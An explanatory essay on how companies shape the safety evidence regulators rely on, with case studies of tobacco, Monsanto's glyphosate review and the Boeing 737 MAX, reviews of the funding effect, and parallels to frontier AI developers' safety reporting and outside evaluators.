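# Industry influence on safety science and regulation, with lessons for frontier AI developers

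## How company evidence enters safety regulation

Before a company can sell a new drug or pesticide, it usually has to persuade a government agency that the product is safe. The agency's scientists read studies of the product, which the company itself usually commissioned, and advise on whether to allow it. A company that pays for a study of its own product is the study's sponsor, and sponsored studies supply much of the evidence behind safety decisions on medicines, chemicals and food. Researchers have studied for decades how much this arrangement biases the evidence. The same question now applies to AI, because the companies that build the most capable systems also produce most of the evidence about the dangers of those systems.

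Fraud is one concern, but a company can also shape a safety file without falsifying any data, through choices that a competent scientist could defend individually.

### Regulatory science

Regulatory science is research and analysis done to inform an official decision about a product or hazard. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, recalls in *Expertise and Regulatory Science* that she introduced it as a distinct kind of science in her 1990 book *The Fifth Branch*. Others had used similar terms. Brigitte Nerlich notes in *You say regulatory science, I say mandated science* (Making Science Public, 2014) that Jasanoff had earlier called it "policy-relevant science" and chose the new label to mark a contrast with ordinary research. Jasanoff's *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (1993) describes the contrast roughly as follows.

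| | Regulatory science | Research science |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Findings that bear on policy | Original and significant findings |
| Setting | Government and industry | Universities |
| Output | Studies and data analyses, often unpublished | Published papers |
| Timetable | Legal deadlines, political pressure | Open-ended |
| Possible responses to evidence | Accept or reject | Accept, reject or wait for more data |
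| Who holds the scientists to account | Legislators, courts, the media | Other scientists |
| Standards | Approved protocols, agency guidelines, legal tests of sufficiency | Methods that peers accept, statistical significance |

A university researcher with a puzzling result can repeat the experiment next year, but a regulator facing a legal deadline has to act on what is in the file. Doing nothing also has consequences for the people who use the product or go without it. Jasanoff (2015), in *Serviceable Truths*, therefore describes the goal as knowledge that is scientifically acceptable and good enough for a reasoned decision, without making people exposed to a risk wait for an "impossible scientific certainty".

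Jasanoff warns that both columns are ideal types, and that real science seldom fits either. She also stresses that experts can disagree honestly. Toxicologists and epidemiologists, for instance, may disagree about what counts as a properly controlled experiment. So a dispute over a safety study is not in itself a sign that someone paid for an opinion. But when several methods are respectable, a sponsor can choose the one that suits its interests.

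### Why regulators rely on company studies

A company seeking US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for a drug must test the drug and send the agency the evidence, which FDA physicians, statisticians and other scientists then review, according to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*. The FDA does not normally test the drugs itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, the company starts with laboratory and animal tests, applies for permission to test the drug in people, runs three phases of trials with growing numbers of participants, and then submits an application containing its data and analysis.

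There are good reasons for a product's maker to supply the evidence on its safety. The maker has the product before anyone else does. Its staff know how they made it and what went wrong, and they already have the data from its development. The maker also stands to profit, which is a reason for it to pay for the testing.

Another reason companies supply the evidence is the legal burden of proof, which determines who must produce evidence and who loses if it is insufficient. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381*, a European Parliament and Council law on assessing risks in the food chain, argues that people, animals and the environment are safer when the applicant carries this burden. Otherwise officials would have to prove a product unsafe before they could ban it, and an untested product could stay on sale in the meantime.

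In 2017, more than a million Europeans backed a petition to ban the weedkiller glyphosate and to base EU pesticide evaluations only on published studies commissioned by public authorities. The European Commission replied in its *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens' Initiative* (2017). In a memo issued at the same time, the European Commission (2017) said that a single study costs from several thousand to several million euros, and that public money should not pay for studies that help a company market its product. Authorities could choose the laboratories and still charge the companies, which weakens this objection. But the Commission also said that applications require so many studies that commissioning them all "may prove to be challenging", as quoted by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory in *EU Commission ignores demands of European Citizens' Initiative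 "Stop Glyphosate"*.

Ignoring unpublished company studies would also discard evidence. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans, but the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard. The European Commission attributes the difference mainly to what each body examined. IARC considered only published studies, and looked at finished weedkillers as well as glyphosate itself. The EU assessors looked at glyphosate alone, and also had unpublished studies from the applicants. They therefore saw more of the evidence, but outsiders could not check the unpublished part. The disagreement between the agencies does not show which one judged the cancer risk correctly.

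The case for making companies produce and pay for evidence is therefore strong, but it does not justify letting them control every detail of the research. Under the 2019 EU law, a company planning an application for a new product can ask EFSA what the file must contain, though the company remains responsible for designing the studies.

### From research question to official decision

To sell a new weedkiller in the EU, a company tests the active substance, the ingredient that kills the weeds, and applies to one member state, whose experts draft an assessment. EFSA and the other member states review the draft. The Commission then proposes a decision, and a committee of national representatives votes on it. If the Commission approves the substance, each country decides whether to allow the products that contain it.

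*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to group the ways firms can obstruct knowledge of risks into four practices. Firms can influence what information is produced, control who sees it, shape how credible it seems, and avoid acknowledging the risks. A company can have opportunities for all four even if nobody there invents or alters any data.

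A company first influences what information exists by choosing which questions to study. In a hypothetical case, a company runs the cancer study that the rules require. One of its toxicologists also suggests studying whether exposure in the womb affects the developing brain. No rule requires that study, so the company does not run it and has no bad result to hide.

The laboratory feeds the substance to 50 rats and keeps 50 others on ordinary feed. The company also plans to compare the exposed rats with historical controls, which are untreated rats from the laboratory's past studies. The tumour rate in those studies varied from 0 to 16 percent. Jasanoff notes that many scientists use historical controls alongside animals from the current experiment. They can help show whether a result is unusual, but they can also hide a real increase, because feed, breeding and methods may have differed in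 the earlier studies.

The company has the pathologist count only malignant tumours. Benign growths, some of which might have become malignant, go into a separate table.

Seven rats in the exposed group and one in the unexposed group have tumours, and the company's statistician has to choose how to analyse the result. If the substance had no effect and the eight cases had fallen among the 100 rats by chance, seven or more would land in the exposed group about 3 percent of the time. A split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 6 percent of the time. Scientists commonly call a result statistically significant when this figure is below 5 percent. The increase in tumours is therefore significant under the first calculation, a one-sided test, but not under the second, a two-sided test. One can defend the one-sided test because the purpose of a safety study is to detect harm.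 The company uses the two-sided test, which is conventional in many fields and gives fewer false alarms but misses more real harms.

A sponsor can find and fund a laboratory that already prefers two-sided tests and historical controls, without pressing anyone to make these choices. Shifting a field by funding researchers whose honest methods already give favourable results is called industrial selection.

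A company can limit who sees unfavourable results through selective publication, which means releasing favourable results while withholding or delaying others. For example, it might publish a reassuring study of skin irritation in a journal but leave a tumour study as an unpublished report. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes how the tobacco industry selectively published research it had funded. Contracts can also keep results unpublished. *Transparency in Public Science* (Jasanoff, 2006) describes a University of California scientist who worked for a firm hired by the maker of the weedkiller atrazine. The scientist found that atrazine lowered testosterone in male tadpoles, but the contract prevented the scientist from publishing. Jasanoff accepts that some secrecy is legitimate, for example to protect patients' privacy or a firm's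 trade secrets. This makes illegitimate secrecy harder for outsiders to spot.

The company then assembles its submission. It has a small early study, done for another country's regulator, in which some animals fared badly. Its managers decide that the study is not relevant and leave it out. Giving a regulator some of the relevant studies but not others is called selective submission, and it can break the law even if everything in the file is accurate. EU rules require pesticide companies to submit all the safety studies they have performed, but *Study Suggests that Pesticide Safety Assessment in EU Obstructed by Companies* (Food Safety Magazine, 2023) describes Stockholm research that identified toxicity data EU regulators had not received. The 2019 law requires both companies and laboratories to notify EFSA of studies intended for an application, so that EFSA can notice when one is missing.

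In its interpretation of the tumour study, the company correctly writes that the tumour rate was within the historical range and that the increase was not statistically significant. Someone who reads only the summary will not learn that the exposed rats had seven times as many tumours as the unexposed rats in the same study. This is framing, the presentation of accurate results so that they support a more favourable conclusion than they warrant. The company could make its interpretation seem more credible through ghostwriting, in which company staff or contractors write material that appears under other people's names. For example, its staff could draft a review article for professors to sign.

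Having called the tumours a chance finding, the company acknowledges no possible risk, plans no further study and proposes no warning. Caution can be hard to tell from denial here, because every large organisation forms some first impressions that turn out to be wrong, and somebody has to decide which first impressions to pursue. Jasanoff cites the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck's research director had written in an e-mail in 2000 that the cardiovascular effects "are clearly there". The company later described this as an unchecked first impression of the data.

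With the full tumour report, a careful government toxicologist could undo part of this by adding in the benign growths, setting aside the historical controls and running the one-sided test. The company never did the brain study, so there are no results to recover. The missing early study is almost as hard to deal with unless somebody has a record that it exists.

### Conflicts of interest, the funding effect and capture

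The company's toxicologists have a conflict of interest, meaning a financial or personal tie that could sway their judgement, whether or not it does. Disclosing the tie lets readers allow for possible bias. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the seventeen people who wrote a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. This failure to disclose does not show whether the article's advice was wrong.

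The funding effect is the tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor more often than other studies do. Its size varies with the field and the method of counting. Because it is a pattern across many studies, it cannot show that any particular study is biased. It could also have causes other than bias. For example, companies may pay mainly for trials of products they already have good reason to think will work.

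Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. A study of news reports about AI companies, described in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, looks for signs of "corporate capture", a broader term that also covers other public bodies. Capture is a different problem from biased evidence, because a regulator with no loyalty to an industry can still approve a dangerous product if the evidence it receives is misleading, and a captured regulator can ignore accurate evidence.

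### Frontier AI developers and their safety documents

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, analyse data and do many other tasks. Several developers have published safety policies that set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these policies and finds that they share some elements but differ substantially in others, such as how heavily a company relies on numerical test scores.

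Developers report the results in two main kinds of document. A system card is a developer's published report on the tests and safeguards of a particular model. A risk report is its published assessment of the dangers posed by its models and practices, so it can also cover how the company uses and protects models internally. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) traces how a concern about a model's abilities passes through thresholds, tests, the design of safeguards, internal review and selective disclosure before it appears in such a document. Along the way, the developer makes choices much like the weedkiller company's. It decides which dangers to test for, what to compare the model with, how hard the testers should try to bring out a dangerous ability, and which results to publish.

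Outsiders have trouble checking those decisions. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that the opacity of AI development makes developers' self-reported safety claims difficult or impossible to assess. The companies also do a large share of AI safety research and have become less open about their results, according to AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen*. This does not prove that a given system card is misleading. A developer may have sound reasons to withhold details, for instance if those details would help somebody build a weapon.

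A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or checks its safety claims. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists such evaluators separately from developers' own teams when it assigns research problems. In practice, an evaluator's independence depends on who pays it, what it may examine and whether it can publish without permission. Some third-party evaluators, called embedded evaluators, work inside the developer with access like an employee's. They can see more than outsiders who test only the finished model, but they also work more closely with the people whose claims they are checking.

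Developers and evaluators may also put their evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case has to state its conclusion and show how the evidence supports it, so reviewers can challenge particular steps in the argument. A system card can instead list test results and leave readers to draw their own conclusions.

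## What company files and official inquiries show

The weedkiller company in the earlier example was hypothetical, but cigarette makers, the pesticide company Monsanto and the aircraft maker Boeing have had to give internal records to courts or investigators. Those records let outsiders compare what a company's staff knew with what the company told officials and the public.

### Tobacco

By the early 1950s, several studies had found far more smokers among lung cancer patients than among other patients. Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research in February 1953 and concluded in an internal report that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between smoking and lung cancer. Late that year, Ernst Wynder and colleagues reported that 44 percent of the mice whose backs they had painted with cigarette tar developed skin cancer. The press covered the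 result widely, and tobacco shares fell.

In mid-December 1953, the heads of most of the large US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Liggett & Myers stayed away because its managers preferred to ignore the controversy. The others turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, whose staff noted that the executives wanted a long-term campaign that was "entirely 'pro-cigarettes'". The firm advised them to sponsor research, and to put the word "research" in their new committee's name because this would make its statements more credible.

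The companies announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in newspaper advertisements across the country in January 1954. They said they believed their products did not injure health, and promised to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". The committee's scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a respected geneticist who had once run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. A board of outside scientists chose which projects to fund. The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research and spent roughly $300 million before it closed in the late 1990s.

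Much of that money paid for competent research on genetics, viruses and the general biology of cancer. The scientists who took it did not have to falsify anything, or even doubt that smoking caused cancer. But the companies could cite work on inherited susceptibility when they claimed that the cause of lung cancer was still an open question. True findings can mislead people if a company promotes only the convenient ones. The grants also let the companies say they were looking for the answer.

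The industry's lawyers could use a separate channel, known as special projects, to bypass the scientific board and fund work that might help in lawsuits. The Council could also put pressure on researchers. In the early 1970s it paid Freddy Homburger, who ran a private laboratory, to expose hamsters to cigarette smoke. Some developed growths in the larynx that he considered cancerous. He later testified that the Council's representatives had urged him to use a milder term and threatened his funding.

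By the late 1950s, many of the tobacco industry's scientists had privately concluded that smoking caused lung cancer. Three British tobacco scientists toured American laboratories in 1958 and reported that all but one of the people they met believed it did. The companies kept disputing the link in public for decades.

Nobody needed approval to sell cigarettes in the United States, so the burden of proof lay with the government. The companies could delay action by keeping the question of harm open. The Surgeon General's advisers concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and Congress then required a mild warning on packs. The FDA did not gain authority over cigarettes until 2009.

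The argument over second-hand smoke followed a similar course. In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking women married to heavy smokers died of lung cancer at about twice the rate of those married to non-smokers. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, publicised a statistician's criticism of the study. That summer, a lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that two scientists who advised the German industry thought Hirayama was right and believed the Institute knew it. The memo is only hearsay about what the Institute's staff believed, but it shows that a company lawyer had heard that industry advisers accepted Hirayama's finding.

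Philip Morris's laboratory in Cologne exposed rats to the smoke that drifts from the burning end of a cigarette, and found it about four times as toxic, gram for gram, as the smoke that smokers inhale. The company published little of this work. In 1988, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which paid for studies of other indoor pollutants as well as smoke. Review articles by people with industry ties were much more likely than other reviews to conclude that second-hand smoke is harmless.

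In January 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classified second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen and estimated that it killed about 3,000 American non-smokers a year through lung cancer. Tobacco companies sued, arguing among other things that the EPA had in effect used a one-sided statistical test. The EPA replied that second-hand smoke contains the same carcinogens as inhaled smoke, so the only plausible effect was an increase in cancer. A federal judge sided with the companies in 1998, but an appeals court threw out that ruling in 2002 because the EPA's report was only advisory and the courts could not review it. The companies had a real methodological point, as sponsors often do, and arguing it gave them several years to tell legislators that the science was in dispute.

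The US government had meanwhile brought a civil racketeering case against tobacco companies. The trial lasted nine months, and the companies could call witnesses and contest the documents. The judge ruled against them in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2006). In an opinion of more than 1,600 pages, the judge found that the companies had covered up the health risks of smoking for decades, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* quotes Philip Morris and its parent company as saying the ruling was "not supported by the law or the evidence". An appeals court upheld the main findings in 2009.

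The penalties were light, and the judge said an earlier appeals ruling had prevented heavier ones, the Los Angeles Times reported. The companies had to run corrections in newspapers and on television, but their appeals delayed those until 2017, according to the American Lung Association. The judge also ordered them to keep publishing, for another 15 years, the internal documents they produced in US smoking and health lawsuits, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*. Historians can therefore study this industry in far more detail than almost any other.

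### Glyphosate

In 2000, the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a safety review of Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate weedkiller. Its named authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, disclosed no conflicts of interest and concluded that under expected conditions of use Roundup "does not pose a health risk", as Alexander Kaurov and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes recount in an Undark essay (2025).

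Monsanto's part in writing the review became public in 2017, when people who blamed glyphosate for their non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, sued the company. In emails, its staff had discussed producing a new paper with outside scientists. One employee suggested that Monsanto could save money by writing the paper itself, and the scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review the same way, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026).

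Monsanto denied ghostwriting the review. It said its scientist had made only minor edits, and pointed out that the acknowledgements thanked Monsanto staff. From those thanks, an attentive reader could have learned that the company had helped, but not that its scientists may have drafted the text. The email is strong evidence because the employee had no obvious reason to invent the precedent. However, the employee wrote it about fifteen years after the event, and it does not show how much of the review Monsanto wrote.

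In *The afterlife of a ghost-written paper* (2025), Kaurov and Oreskes concluded that the review had considerable influence on scientists, policymakers and the public over two decades. Public health agencies in several countries kept citing it "without caveat even after the 2017 revelations", they wrote in a passage quoted by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know in *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*. The emails had been widely reported by then, but nobody had attached a warning to the article itself, so an official who looked it up would have found what appeared to be an ordinary peer-reviewed paper.

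The two researchers then asked the journal to retract the review. Kaurov told AgFunderNews in *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic* that they had assumed somebody had already asked. The journal retracted it in late 2025, eight years after the emails came out. Its editor cited Monsanto's undisclosed role and the possibility that the company had paid the authors. The editor also objected that the review based its conclusions about cancer entirely on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other long-term animal studies existed at the time. The retraction notice, quoted by the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle, called the article a "hallmark paper" in the debate over glyphosate and cancer that "had a significant impact on regulatory decision-making".

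Regulators dispute that last point. EFSA said in 2017 that the ghostwriting allegations, even if true, would not change its assessment, because its experts had relied mainly on the original studies and their raw data rather than reviews. The EPA said after the retraction that it had never based a regulatory conclusion on the article. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, said that regulators around the world had made their own assessments and found glyphosate safe. Settling this would require the agencies' working papers, because a citation does not show whether an official relied on a review heavily or mentioned it in passing.

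In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (2026), toxicologists including Borgert and Abdollahi called for the journal to reverse the retraction. One signatory is Helmut Greim, and the outside scientists whose names the Monsanto employee had suggested using included a Greim. Retraction Watch reported in June 2026 that the publisher of another journal, *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*, was investigating two more glyphosate papers.

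Ghostwriting does not show that glyphosate is harmful. Kaurov told AgFunderNews that neither he nor Oreskes is a toxicologist, and that they picked the review as an example of ghostwriting. The Science Media Centre published Kaurov's comments on the retraction in *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, and asked pesticide experts to comment separately on the overall evidence. That evidence is mixed. A large study of US pesticide users found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin's lymphoma in 2018, while a 2019 pooled analysis found a 41 percent higher risk of the disease among the most heavily exposed people.

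The disagreement between official bodies also has causes other than ghostwriting. Like EFSA, the EPA disagrees with IARC and considers glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer in humans. In a 2019 article, Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who has been a paid expert for people suing Monsanto, compared the evidence that the EPA and IARC had used. He counted how many genotoxicity assays, which test whether a substance damages genetic material, showed signs of damage.

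| Substance tested | Positive results in company assays cited by the EPA | Positive results in published assays |
|---|---|---|
| Glyphosate alone | 1 of 52 | 35 of 52 |
| Finished weedkillers | 0 of 43 | 49 of 65 |

The EPA relied mostly on the company assays and IARC mostly on the published ones. The EPA's analysis covered only 51 of the 118 assays in IARC's main tables. IARC gave more weight than the EPA did to the finished weedkillers, which contain other ingredients that may themselves be toxic. The EPA concentrated on the small amounts the general public eats in food, while IARC also considered farm workers and others with higher exposures. The two bodies were answering somewhat different questions, because IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while the EPA has to judge whether it is likely to do so in permitted use.

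Bias in the company studies is only one possible explanation for the striking difference in the table. Journals tend to prefer positive results, so the published assays may overstate the danger. Companies mostly run the standard tests that regulators require, while academics choose from a wider range of methods, some more sensitive and some less reliable. Damage to genetic material in an assay also does not always lead to cancer. Benbrook's comparison explains how the two bodies could disagree without either misreading its evidence, but it does not establish which set of assays better reflects the danger.

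### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's case differs from the other two because some of the company's employees were also working for the regulator. A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can sell a new airliner. Under a system called delegated certification, the FAA can authorise the manufacturer's employees to check parts of the design on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees, whom it called authorized representatives, but they were supposed to represent the FAA in their certification work.

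The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same. A company's engineers know the aircraft better than any official could, and delegating routine checks is meant to let the agency concentrate on new or safety-critical features. On the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, a few months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. These figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the result of an 18-month investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

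The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. As a result, the nose tended to rise too far in certain manoeuvres, which could make the wings lose lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. Every MAX had two sensors that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, but MCAS acted on readings from only one at a time.

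Boeing had a strong commercial reason to play the software down. It was losing ground to a new Airbus model, and it wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training. Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing had to give a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had an option on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

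In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing staff repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew about it. The House staff found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. Boeing replied that no rule required it to share those documents. The result was a good reason to test more pilots, although one slow response does not show how long a typical pilot would take.

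In 2013, Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, they worried that stressing its novelty could bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS within the company but describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system that also adjusted the tail. An authorized representative agreed to the plan. The House staff acknowledged that the description was technically accurate, so this is an unusually well-documented case of framing rather than false statement.

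In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more control over the tail at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who gave permission did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request. One of the managers, the chief project engineer Michael Teal, told the staff that he had not known at the time that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. If so, part of the problem was that Boeing's managers lacked information that its engineers had.

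That June, after a test flight, an authorized representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings. Colleagues at Boeing discounted the concerns, and the representative did not report them to the FAA.

The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta led MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, false readings set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing 157 people. Maintenance problems contributed to the first crash. A mechanic had fitted a faulty second-hand sensor, and the crew of the previous flight had not recorded how they regained control.

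Boeing had also delivered about 200 aircraft on which a related warning, meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed, might not work. A software error disabled it on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. An authorized representative consented to the delay, and Boeing did not tell its customers until after the Lion Air crash.

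The House staff blamed Boeing's design assumptions and lack of openness, and the FAA's weak oversight, which they attributed to regulatory capture. They had some direct evidence of capture. FAA managers had overruled the agency's experts and sided with Boeing, for example over lightning protection on Boeing's 787. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a whistleblower gave to the committee, 39 percent of the authorized representatives who replied said they had experienced "undue pressure".

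Members of one party wrote that report, but bodies with less of a political stake reached compatible conclusions. The FAA had asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review the certification. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's checks on it were adequate. The information the FAA did have was fragmented among different groups of officials. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing may also have had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had little experience of key parts of the aircraft. The reviewers thought that even extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved.

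The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had still significantly misunderstood MCAS. It also found that the structure of Boeing's delegated unit did not give its members enough independence. The House staff also accepted that some of the representatives' failures to pass on information had broken no FAA rule. A company can evidently leave a regulator badly mistaken about a product while following most of the procedures meant to prevent this.

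Boeing rejected the charge of concealment. In a September 2020 letter to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it said its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS, by name, and had described it as new. The committee's staff agreed that Boeing had given the FAA some such information. They also wrote that it was difficult to know whether Boeing had kept information from pilots through deliberate deception or poor judgement.

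The courts have not settled the question of intent either. Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States and separately charged its former chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, whom a jury acquitted in 2022. The Justice Department later agreed to drop the case against the company if Boeing paid or invested another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and a judge dismissed it in November 2025. The agreement lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant instead of an independent monitor, according to Fortune (2025). The judge said he had no authority to block the deal, but that it "fails to secure the necessary accountability", as quoted by Insurance Journal (2026). Relatives of the victims appealed, and the Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled against them in March 2026.

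In December 2020, Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information to the FAA and gave the agency more say over which company employees may act on its behalf.

### The limits of internal documents

Internal documents, such as the minutes of a meeting where somebody decided how to describe a product, are the best evidence of what people in a company intended. Comparing hundreds of published studies may reveal that sponsored ones look suspiciously favourable, but it can't establish what the sponsors intended.

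Company files and official inquiries are poor evidence of how common such conduct is. Courts made the tobacco companies and Monsanto hand over their files because people had fallen ill and sued. Boeing gave records to Congress because 346 people had died. Hardly anyone outside a company reads its internal emails if its product appears to have hurt nobody, so these cases cannot show whether one company in three behaves this way or one in three hundred. For the same reason, the tobacco files cannot establish some critics' claim that AI companies behave like tobacco companies.

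The error could make industry look worse or better than it is. Companies that reported every bad result leave no scandal to write about, so misconduct is overrepresented. But many lawsuits end in settlements that keep the documents sealed, lawyers can withhold some records as privileged, and managers who expect a lawsuit learn not to put things in writing. Some harms, such as a slight increase in a common cancer, may never lead to a lawsuit because nobody can trace a particular case to the product.

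Even within a single case, outsiders see only a selection of the documents. The House committee received about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, and its report quotes a tiny fraction of them. Lawyers for people suing a company pick its most damaging emails. Engineers on a large project raise many worries that come to nothing, and after a crash the one that proved right is easy to find. To judge how badly colleagues erred in discounting the Boeing representative's warning about faulty sensors, outsiders would need to know how many similar warnings those colleagues received and how those turned out.

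A company's files also cannot show how much its conduct changed an official decision. The Monsanto email shows how the company thought about authorship, but EFSA may well be right that its assessment would have been the same without the review. To measure how far sponsorship shifts results, researchers need many studies of similar products, including ones that never caused a scandal.

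## Comparing studies by who paid for them

The simplest way to measure the average effect of sponsorship is to collect studies of similar products, sort them by who paid for them, and compare how often the results in each group favour the product.

### Drugs and medical devices

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review of 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded by other sources. The reviewers did the work for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. They pooled the figures from papers that had measured the same thing.

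| What the reviewers compared | Relative risk, sponsored against other studies | 95 percent confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
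| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

A relative risk is the proportion in one group divided by the proportion in another, so 1 means no difference. If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, a relative risk of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

The row on harms matters most for safety regulation, but it has the weakest evidence. Only four papers contributed to it, and the reviewers rated this evidence very low in quality. The interval ranges from sponsored studies reporting favourable safety results a third less often than other studies to reporting them nearly three times as often. The review is therefore much better evidence about claims that a product works than about claims that it is safe.

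In sponsored studies, the conclusions also matched the results less often than in other studies. We would expect this if some sponsors were framing accurate results too favourably.

The reviewers then looked at standard risk-of-bias ratings, which medical researchers use to judge how well a trial was run. The ratings cover things such as whether patients were assigned to the drug at random, whether recruiting staff could guess the next patient's treatment, how many patients dropped out, and whether the trial's report left out some outcomes. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on these points and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who is getting which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsored studies have a bias that the standard ratings do not detect.

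The main estimate has been stable. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* summarises an earlier edition of the review, which covered 48 papers and put the relative risk of favourable results at 1.24. The 2017 edition includes papers published up to early 2015.

### Tobacco smoke, sugary drinks and plastics

Reviews of second-hand smoke all assess the same smoke, so tobacco companies could not attribute favourable conclusions to a better product, as a drug company can when its own trials succeed more often. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 such reviews from 1980 to 1995. Two trained assessors graded the quality of each review without knowing who had written it. Thirty-nine reviews concluded that second-hand smoke was not harmful, and authors with tobacco industry ties had written 29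 of those. When Barnes and Bero controlled for article quality, peer review, topic and year, only the author's ties predicted the conclusion.

They reported an odds ratio of 88.4, with a very wide interval of 16.4 to 476.5. Affiliated authors were about seven times as likely as other authors to find no harm, with 29 of 31 affiliated reviews finding none, against 10 of the other 75. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported the affiliated share as 94 percent, but it also described affiliated authors as 88 times more likely to find no harm, which is a common misreading of an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the cases where it happens divided by the cases where it doesn't, so they climb steeply when nearly everyone in a group agrees.

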